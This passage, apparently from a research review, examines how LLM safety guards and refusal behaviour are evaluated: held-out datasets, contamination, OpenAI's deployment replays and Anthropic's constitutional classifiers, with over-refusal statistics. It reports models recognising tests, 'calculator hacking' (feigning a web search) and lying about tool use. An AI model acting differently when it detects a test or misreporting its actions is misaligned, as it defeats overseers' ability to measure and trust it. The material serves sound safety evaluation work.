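| Contains an email header | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2 |

The email header mattered to the classifier almost entirely because of dataset C. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend on the cut-off, and the Llama figure changes to 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

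A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of password extraction, a feature that correctly detects password extraction will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap alone accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts found in the Llama model, so this could affect the count a lot. When Fomin removed all 14, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

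Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Weighting datasets or attack types differently in training lowered held-out accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the labels had no effect. Deleting the shortcut features from the Gemma classifier raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for keeping information that identifies the dataset, raised it by 0.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely between datasets.

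Markov and colleagues reported that a similar penalty worked much better for OpenAI's moderation filter. But they had unlabelled texts from the traffic on which they tested the filter, so training could reduce the difference between the training data and that traffic. Fomin's classifier was trained without any samples from the held-out dataset.

### Uneven gains on unseen datasets

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) used the same kind of test for a different task. Privacy rules often stop operators from reading users' requests, so the researchers wanted another model to estimate when a guard's decision was wrong. They held out each of 13 datasets in turn, most of which also appear in Fomin's collection.

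The guard Qwen3Guard-8B was right 68% of the time, averaged across the datasets, so assuming that all its decisions were correct would give the same accuracy. Given ten labelled examples from the other datasets, GPT-5.4 judged the guard's decisions correctly up to 79% of the time. That is a useful gain on average, but the best version beat the assumption on only six of the 13 held-out datasets. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained on thousands of examples did worse than the assumption, at 65%.

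This result fits the view that a capable model already has the relevant concept and needs only a few examples to apply it, while heavy training on the wrong sources teaches the model their quirks. However, GPT-5.4 is also much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, so showing that the training caused the worse result would require testing the same model with a few examples and with heavy training.

### Public prompts and new ones

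Outsiders can't retrain a company's guard model with one dataset left out, and often don't know what data it was trained on, but they can test it on new prompts they write themselves. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, and Young describes it as the best at generalising.

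These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only ten of the new ones are. A guard that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set. Young also reports accuracy on all the harmful prompts combined, which is enough to estimate how many each guard caught in each set. The ranges below allow for any number of correct answers on the ten harmless new prompts.

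| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drop is real and very large for the three most accurate guards. LlamaGuard-3-8B also seems to lose 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its loss comes from the different mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half in both sets. Its small gap is less impressive than it looks, because it started with lower accuracy and had less room to fall, and because it gave no verdict that Young's software could read for over a third of the harmful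 prompts.

Contamination could explain some of the drop for the better guards. A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Many of the public prompts are jailbreaks that circulated online in 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to collect them. A guard could also have overfitted to the style of such prompts without seeing these particular ones. Young acknowledges that the results can't distinguish these causes.

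The new prompts are also harder. Young wrote most of them to hide a harmful purpose behind a business or research setting, and no guard got more than a quarter of the business prompts right. Some of the labels are also questionable. In one example, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing the vendor database. Nothing in the message alone gives much reason to block it, and many policies would allow an answer. A lower score on such prompts may reflect a difference in policy rather than a brittle refusal boundary.

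A combination of these explanations is most likely, with difficulty playing a large part. Two more sets of prompts would help separate them. New prompts written as bluntly as the public ones would test for contamination, since only the exact items would be unfamiliar. Public prompts rewritten with a business setting would test the effect of the framing. The 145 prompts are deliberate attempts to get past a guard, not a sample of natural requests, and with so few of them the margin of error is about eight points. With only ten harmless prompts, the set also can't show whether guards wrongly block unfamiliar but legitimate requests.

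### When the test was in the training data

Contamination is easier to prove when developers examine their own data. *Baszta*'s developers audited the training pool for their Polish safety classifier and found 899 of the 900 test items from PL-Guard, a public benchmark. They had added the test set as an ordinary source of training data, and they excluded it from their evaluation after the audit.

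The developers did keep another benchmark, Gadzi Język, out of training. Two common training techniques lowered the classifier's average F1 across categories on this benchmark, although both raised it on data from the training sources. A team that looked only at the same-source scores would have adopted both. But the developers also used Gadzi Język to choose their best model, so that model's score on it is probably too high. A dataset gradually stops being an unseen source if a team keeps using it to make decisions, even if no model trains on it.

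Another weakness of Gadzi Język is that 97% of its items involve crime, so a classifier that labels every item only as crime gets an F1 of 0.910 when all the decisions are pooled. An unseen dataset needs enough harmless requests to expose such a classifier.

Searching for copied text is a common way to check for contamination. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compares test items with training data for shared sequences of one to 13 words and finds none of ten words or more. This is good evidence that nobody copied the test items word for word, but the check wouldn't detect paraphrases or two requests built from the same template. "Give me step-by-step instructions for" is five words long, so many requests could share it and still pass. The check also doesn't cover the underlying model's pretraining data. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a commercial detector,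 the pretraining data of modern detectors almost certainly included well-known prompt injection datasets.

A detector can fail on new data because the data tests a different task, so the failure doesn't prove contamination. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open detector called protectai-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlap with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, and takes this as evidence of memorisation. But protectai-v2 probably failed on JailbreakBench because its developers built it to detect prompt injections, and the harmful half of the unseen set consists of plain harmful requests. Fomin found that the same detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests and 100% of attempts to extract a password.

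The researchers' own detector scored 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.714 on JailbreakBench. The second score is close to the 0.667 that a filter would get by flagging every JailbreakBench prompt, since half of them are harmful.

### Held-out generators in system cards

OpenAI's recent system cards include both kinds of test. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports two tests of resistance to prompt injection. It states explicitly, as few developers do, that both are splits of the training data and therefore don't measure how well the model generalises to new attacks.

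OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) drops those two tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them. To test jailbreaks, OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Half the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker that had not generated any training data. Another test used held-out attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the ones used in training, and let them respond to the model's answers over several turns. After training had finished, OpenAI also built several of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions.

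Including prompts from a source the model has never seen is clearly better than a random split, because the model's refusals then can't depend only on the habits of one familiar attacker. But if half the prompts come from a familiar attacker, an overall refusal rate of 95% could mean 95% on both halves, or 100% on the familiar half and 90% on the other, so developers need to report the two halves separately to show the difference. These tests also contain only harmful requests, so they can reveal missed violations but not false refusals.

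### When an unseen source is still familiar

A new generator may produce the same patterns as the old one. Suppose a developer tests the frame rule on requests from a second language model, which uses the frame in 80% of its harmful requests and 5% of its harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, the rule would classify 87.5% of requests correctly, which looks like reasonable generalisation. But on the natural requests in the worked example, it would still catch only 10% of violations and refuse 20% of harmless requests.

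When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifier's combined accuracy on them was 71.1%. When both were missing from training, it fell to 44.6%. The two datasets produce similar activations, so training on one had raised accuracy on the other. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point. Fomin also found many exact duplicates among the harmless datasets, so copies of some "unseen" prompts were still in the training data.

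Generated datasets can resemble each other because developers start from the same lists of harmful requests, use the same few language models and copy each other's instructions. *UniGuard* (2026), which describes a guard trained partly on generated data, warns that such data may carry over biases from its source datasets and its generator, and that a good benchmark score does not guarantee safety in real use. Eighteen datasets therefore provide less independent evidence than eighteen unrelated ones would. A stricter test would exclude from training all data that shares a generator, a set of starting examples or a research group with the test data.

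Even then, the result would apply only to sources like those in the collection. Real traffic could be harder than the held-out datasets, because users leave out facts and mix purposes, or easier, because most users aren't trying to get past a filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a more direct approach for a filter already in use. Its developers built their main test sets from production traffic held out from training, then added an independent set of reproduced attacks to check that the gains weren't specific to their own users.

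## Evaluations built from real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can test a new model on conversations its users have already had. OpenAI began moving its safety tests toward this approach in 2025 and has published enough results to compare the older tests with the newer ones.

### A test that every model passed

OpenAI's Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation consists of requests for content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. A language model grades each response, and the score is the share of responses that don't break the policy. By August 2025, recent models scored so close to 100% that the test no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last. OpenAI planned to stop publishing these results and instead report results from a newer evaluation, Production Benchmarks. Its conversations are more like the ones users have with deployed models. Most have many turns, and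 they are less straightforward than the older requests.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on both sets. Each cell in this table gives the share of safe responses on the standard set, followed by the share on Production Benchmarks.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 100% → 69.2% | 99.1% → 65.8% | 98.3% → 57.3% |
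| Violent crime | 100% → 81.7% | 100% → 84.5% | 100% → 63.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% → 96.7% | 99.0% → 86.2% | 100% → 93.9% |
| Self-harm instructions | 99.5% → 91.0% | 100% → 90.1% | 100% → 73.5% |

(The standard set combines self-harm instructions with statements of intent to self-harm, so the match in the bottom row is looser.)

All three models had perfect scores for violent crime on the older standard set, so it showed no difference between them. On Production Benchmarks, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses in 37% of violent crime conversations, twice the rate of gpt-oss-120b.

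The drop may reflect more than the change from artificial to natural wording, because the newer conversations are also longer and OpenAI designed the set to be harder. Measuring the effect of wording would require a test that varies it independently of length and difficulty. As with other sets of prohibited requests, neither set measures false refusals.

### Hard conversations and ordinary ones

In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI says it built Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average traffic.

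Choosing conversations this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of conversations, but on different ones. The first model would fail every conversation in a test built from its own failures, while the second might do very well. OR-Bench's hard set, chosen from refused requests, has a similar problem.

To measure how often a failure occurs in use, OpenAI needs a random sample of conversations, including ordinary ones about recipes and homework. It piloted such a test for GPT-5.4. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on the challenging prompts with the rates OpenAI measured in ChatGPT after release. Both sets of figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

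| Category | Challenging prompts with an unsafe response | Violations per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 failed on challenging violence prompts 2.5 times as often as on challenging sexual-content prompts, but in actual use it produced prohibited sexual content eight times as often as prohibited violent content. Challenging prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to which ones users will encounter most often.

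The representative figures have a different drawback. They count violations as a share of all replies, while a missed violation rate counts them as a share of prohibited requests. In the notation used earlier, where p is the share of requests that are prohibited and M is the share of those that the model answers,

violations per reply = p × M,

assuming that the model produces prohibited content only when someone asks for it. A rate of 63.4 per 100,000 could mean that 1% of messages ask for harassment and the model complies with 6.3% of them. It could also mean that 0.1% ask for it and the model complies with 63%. The first model has a fairly good refusal boundary and the second a terrible one. But if two models answer the same conversations, p is the same for both, so a model with half the rate of violations also has half the rate of missed violations.

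### GPT-6 and false refusals

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models, meaning that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

The improvement doesn't extend to every subject. An appendix to the full system card gives these results from OpenAI for the models alone, without the filters that surround them in use:

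| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Harmless biology requests not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Cybersecurity, production chats handled safely | 98.3% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic agent tasks handled safely | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

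False refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol. Over the same period, unsafe responses to severe requests nearly disappeared. OpenAI may well consider this a good trade for biology, but a reader told only that refusals fell overall wouldn't know that false refusals in biology had risen.

On synthetic cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Sol did exactly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. On production chats, 4.3% of its responses were unsafe, up from 1.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who ran only the synthetic test would have missed this increase. Artificial wording isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, because the synthetic tests involve agents that carry out tasks and the production tests involve conversation.

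OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. Astra did better than its predecessor on these tests. The DiagSafe pipeline, by contrast, rewrote requests whose intent was unclear.

These results date from September 2026. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still used the challenging prompts in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

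### Replaying conversations with a new model

The representative test for GPT-5.4 grew into Deployment Simulation, a method of giving old conversations to a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it for general readers.

OpenAI first takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with account details and identifying information removed. It keeps each message and the conversation before it, and deletes everything after. If the user with the locked filing cabinet had been talking to GPT-5.2, the sample would contain the hurried message about Dave and the invoices, along with anything said earlier, but not GPT-5.2's answer.

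The new model, say GPT-5.4, then writes its own answer under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT. OpenAI runs an automated audit to find kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers that it doesn't yet track. For the kinds it does track, a language model labels each answer using a fixed set of instructions. If 25 in 100,000 answers are labelled "hate", OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, OpenAI applies the same labelling instructions to real conversations with it and compares the two rates.

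The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' applications.

For GPT-5.4, it forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations:

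- harassment, hate and extremism
- violence, violent wrongdoing and non-violent wrongdoing
- sexual content and sexual content involving minors
- self-harm, reinforcing delusions, and encouraging emotional dependence

The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts, lying about tool use, or falsely claiming to have finished a task. False refusals are not among the 20. The closest is asking for needless confirmation instead of completing a task.

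OpenAI describes the method as a general technique that could estimate any property of a model's behaviour, so forecasting false refusals would mainly require new labelling instructions. Those instructions might be harder to write, because the grader would have to recognise refusals and also decide what the policy permits.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts for the GPT-5 series had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

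A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI compared replays with challenging prompts on nine categories of prohibited content across three releases. When the rate of prohibited content in actual use changed by at least 1.5-fold, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the replays were correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

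The gap between 92% and 54% is uncertain because it rests on only thirteen cases, and three of the six errors made with challenging prompts concern extremism. No model had failed any challenging prompt about extremism, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, which is only a small advantage for the replays.

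Replays also did not clearly outperform the simpler forecast that the new model would behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average accuracy was no better on the statistical measure OpenAI had chosen in advance. They were more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. Developers most want to know about these changes, but nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change that much.

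For example, the GPT-5.4 card estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the true rate to be lower because of its other safeguards, but it measured 63 per 100,000 after release. A revised forecast of 37, which OpenAI finalized after the release but before looking at the outcomes, was further off.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

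To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that changes in what users asked could not contribute to the error. Most of the largest errors remained, so the likely cause was the simulation itself, which ran on different software from ChatGPT. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in users' messages from one release to the next therefore caused relatively little error, which is encouraging for the use of old conversations.

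### When a model can tell that it's being tested

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. If it applies the frame rule to test-like wording and refuses because of that wording, a good score on prohibited requests would overstate how reliably it refuses the same requests from users. A model could also learn to answer the harmless questions in well-known tests that resemble prohibited ones, but still refuse similar questions elsewhere.

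OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or from a test.

| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests, by group | 98.9–100% |

GPT-5.2 identified almost every traditional test, but it classified replays as tests only about as often as it did real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

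Most of the traditional tests in this comparison involve coding, mathematics or opportunities to cheat, but one measures false refusals in tasks where the model acts as an agent. When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised all 318 transcripts from that test as evaluations, but it mentioned being evaluated only twice in its reasoning while doing the tasks. Recognising a test could plausibly affect refusal scores, but the study reports no separate result on whether it changed any refusals, and it didn't include XSTest, OR-Bench or similar sets of short questions.

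Newer models may also recognise replays more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate the responses of the software tools that Astra called. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The 0.76% isn't a clean baseline, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. The simulated tools may also have made the test easier to detect, which would be less of a problem in an ordinary chat.

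OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model showed awareness. So awareness that the models put into words doesn't seem to explain the difference.

### Running the method on WildChat

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests WildChat, which anyone can download, as a substitute for ChatGPT's recent conversations, which outsiders don't have. The researchers took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write replacements. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replacements with those measured in ChatGPT.

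The WildChat replays had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on the replays correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is modest, but surprisingly good for conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two or three years earlier.

Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning, because companies usually don't release it. The grader normally reads that reasoning when it checks for behaviours such as deception. Without it, the average error on these behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be chance. This should matter much less for measuring refusal boundaries, because a refusal is visible in the answer itself.

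The WildChat version would be well suited to measuring false refusals. A researcher could have several companies' models answer the same 3,000 permitted requests and count the refusals. Missed violations would be harder to study this way, because public WildChat releases are filtered for toxicity. OpenAI's researchers don't know whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

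### Simulated users

A replay stops after one answer, so to study longer conversations, OpenAI has another model play the user. OpenAI introduced these tests shortly before GPT-5.4 for conversations about mental health, emotional dependence and self-harm. Because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot says, the conversation can go differently with each model. OpenAI grades every reply, not only the last one as in its standard tests.

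Simulated users fall between fixed prompts and real users. A simulated user can persist after a refusal, reveal something worrying in the eighth message, or accept help and change the subject. But a language model writes the messages, and the earlier comparisons found clear differences between simulated and real users even in searches, customer service and everyday chats. A person in distress may be even harder to imitate, and the simulator is also instructed to put pressure on the model.

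OpenAI describes its simulated users as realistic but presents no measurement of this alongside the results. It did measure the realism of its simulated software tools. A judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same coding session and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more information, including the original session and a copy of the code, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The same test on simulated users would show how far their messages are from real ones.

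Until then, these tests are good evidence that a model can fail over a long conversation, and weak evidence of how often it will.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a developer replays 3,000 conversations and finds no violations. If violations occur at a rate r and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − r)^3,000 ≈ e^(−3,000r).

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding nothing in 3,000 conversations is about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result only rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. In general, finding nothing in n conversations rules out rates above about 3/n.

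Most of the violations in OpenAI's study are much rarer than that. GPT-5.4 produced prohibited self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, so a test of 3,000 conversations would find no cases about 89% of the time. The same test would miss even harassment, which appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, 15% of the time.

Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model's violation rate is 4 per 100,000 conversations and the other's is 8, the expected difference with 100,000 conversations each is four violations, with a standard error of about 3.5. The expected difference reaches two standard errors at about 300,000 conversations per model.

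New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect because an audit may miss a single case. OpenAI assumed that its audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. It also accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. Under those assumptions, a behaviour has to occur about 20 times on average, or roughly once in 35,000 replies, before OpenAI can count on finding it.

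Violations also tend to cluster, as with the widely copied jailbreak text in WildChat. If a few users cause most of the violations, 3,000 conversations provide less information than the formula assumes.

A developer can get more from a small sample by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which the researchers suggest for future versions. In a hypothetical example, a filter marks 2% of traffic as sensitive. The developer replays 3,000 sensitive conversations and finds six violations, then replays 3,000 of the others and finds none. The sensitive part contributes 2% × 6/3,000, or 4 violations per 100,000 conversations overall. But finding none in the sample from the other 98% still allows for up to 98 per 100,000. Oversampling gives a much more precise measure of the violations that the filter can find, but does little to measure harmful requests that the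 filter misses.

False refusals may be much easier to count. If a model wrongly refused 1% of ordinary requests, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 false refusals, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.6% and 1.4%. Sample size is therefore a poor reason to leave them out of the forecasts.

### What a replay leaves out

Errors in automatic grading can badly distort the measured rates of rare violations. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about 100 false flags per 100,000 replies, more than the measured rate of every type of prohibited content except sexual content. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier system cards, and it uses the same ones before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the forecast is tested only against what the grader flags. If the grader misses indirectly worded violations both before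 and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

Traffic also changes over time. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have contributed. A new tool or a news event can prompt requests that don't appear in old conversations. The sample also depends on the old model, because people who learn that it refuses a certain kind of question may stop asking.

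A replayed user can't react to the new model. If GPT-5.4 refused to help with the filing cabinet, the real user might explain that the cabinet belongs to the office, rephrase the request, or give up. The harm from the refusal differs a lot between these cases, but scoring a single answer treats them all the same. Someone with bad intentions might also use a cautious first answer to ask for more. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments, but those estimates didn't include false refusals.

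Only OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. Outsiders may also be unable to test the same model. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the GPT-5 system card identifies the tested models only by family, while OpenAI offers developers dated versions, so an auditor can't tell which version produced the published safety scores.

The forecasts also apply to the model alone. ChatGPT adds other safeguards, which can stop some violations the model would let through and block harmless requests it would have answered.

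## What deployed filters do to ordinary requests

Anthropic has published how it trains the filters around its Claude models and how those filters affect live traffic. The filters learn mostly from generated examples, so the results show how a boundary learned from such data works on real requests.

### Written rules and generated examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. In the published version, the prohibited side covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemical weapons. The permitted side is much longer. It includes household chemicals, school chemistry and fireworks, but also unrelated crimes such as making a fake ID, because the filter is meant to block only chemical weapons content. Some permitted entries reuse words from the prohibited side in innocent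 settings, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Increasing concentration when working". A filter that reacted to "purification" or "concentration" alone would wrongly flag these, so they serve some of the same purpose as contrast pairs.

A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests for each entry, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and adding jailbreak techniques. They also add harmless requests they collected from outside contractors, not from Claude's users.

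One filter reads the user's message. A second reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Adding the generated harmless examples improved the detection of harmful requests by over 40%, even though the training data already included the contractors' pool. The researchers think these examples helped the filter recognise the harmless requests used to set its thresholds. But they dropped one generated set because its "benign" requests were so close to the prohibited categories that they made the labels noisy. Dropping it kept the training data clean but left out some of the cases where a filter most needs training examples.

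### From 44% to 0.38%

An early version of the filter refused about 44% of the traffic from Claude's users. The team had prioritized catching violations in both the design and the thresholds. For the revised version, they expanded the permitted list, produced more varied examples and reset the thresholds.

| Version | Prohibited subject | Effect on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused |
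| Revised | The same | About 1.74% false positives |
| Revised | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

Better methods explain most of the fall, but the lowest figure also reflects narrower rules. That figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. It counts all extra refusals, including correct ones, although Anthropic's later summary describes it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. Requests for chemical weapons are probably rare enough that the difference is small.

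The average hides a much larger effect on people who ask about chemistry. These are the results for the chemical weapons filters:

| Requests | Refused or flagged because of the filters |
|---|---|
| Random conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam set | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level exam set | 26.05% |

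Technical depth is more likely to be the main difficulty here than natural phrasing, since users' own chemistry questions fared much better than GPQA's tidy exam questions. Most of the permitted chemistry entries describe everyday or school-level topics, so a filter could fit the training data partly by treating advanced chemistry as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the classifier's limited understanding of the subject. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same detection rate, as one would expect if better pretraining helps a model learn more from the same examples.

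The low figure on production traffic is only partly due to generated data, because the researchers used real conversations to set the thresholds. They allowed the filters to add at most 0.5 points to the false refusal rate on WildChat conversations with several turns, with looser limits for single messages and for OR-Bench. A developer can always meet such a limit by raising the threshold. If the filter had learned a poor boundary, it would then miss violations among natural requests, but the paper measures missed violations only on deliberate attacks.

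Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to include real traffic in their evaluation sets so that a system stays practical. They say they haven't tested all their advice in controlled experiments, but their results support this recommendation. A team that tested the filters only on GPQA would have expected them to be unusable, and a team that tested only on MMLU would have overestimated the increase in refusals fourfold.

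### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with one that checks the answer together with the request, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own. To save compute, they put a probe in front of this filter. The probe scores all traffic using activations that Claude already computes, and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger filter. The system combines both scores before deciding, so a false alarm from the probe doesn't necessarily block an answer.

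The team ran the final system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran in shadow mode, which means that it scored the traffic without acting on the scores. It flagged 0.05% of queries, and the paper contrasts this with the earlier 0.38%. A comparison of four designs makes the new architecture look less important for false refusals:

| Design | Production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the previous design |
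|---|---|---|
| Previous design (separate filters) | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for request and answer | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The previous design had already reached 0.073% with a strict enough threshold, so most of the improvement from 0.38% did not come from the new architecture. The new architecture's clearest benefits for ordinary users are speed and lower cost. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

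The researchers had set the first two designs in the table to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one refused almost twice as much as the other. The researchers could use WildChat to predict that refusals would be rare, but not which design would refuse less.

The new filters still learn from generated data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better filters, and that generated examples aimed at the intended boundary might also reduce false refusals.

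### How many flags are correct

A very low rate of false flags can still mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are prohibited. Its filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- 1,000 prohibited requests × 95% = 950 correct flags
- 999,000 permitted requests × 0.5% = 4,995 wrong flags

Of the 5,945 flags, only 16% are correct. In the notation used earlier, where p is the prohibited share, M the rate of missed violations and F the rate of false refusals,

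share of flags that are correct = p(1 − M) / [p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F].

The result depends as much on the traffic as on the filter. The next table holds the detection rate at 95% and varies the other two figures.

| Prohibited share of requests | Permitted requests wrongly flagged | Flags per million requests | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5,945 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 1,450 | 66% |
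| 0.01% | 0.5% | About 5,095 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | About 595 | 16% |

In the original example, about five in six flags are mistakes, yet 99.5% of harmless requests go through. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get a false flag about once every ten days. A million harmless requests would produce about 5,000 false flags, enough to cause many complaints, so a stream of complaints doesn't show that a filter is badly trained.

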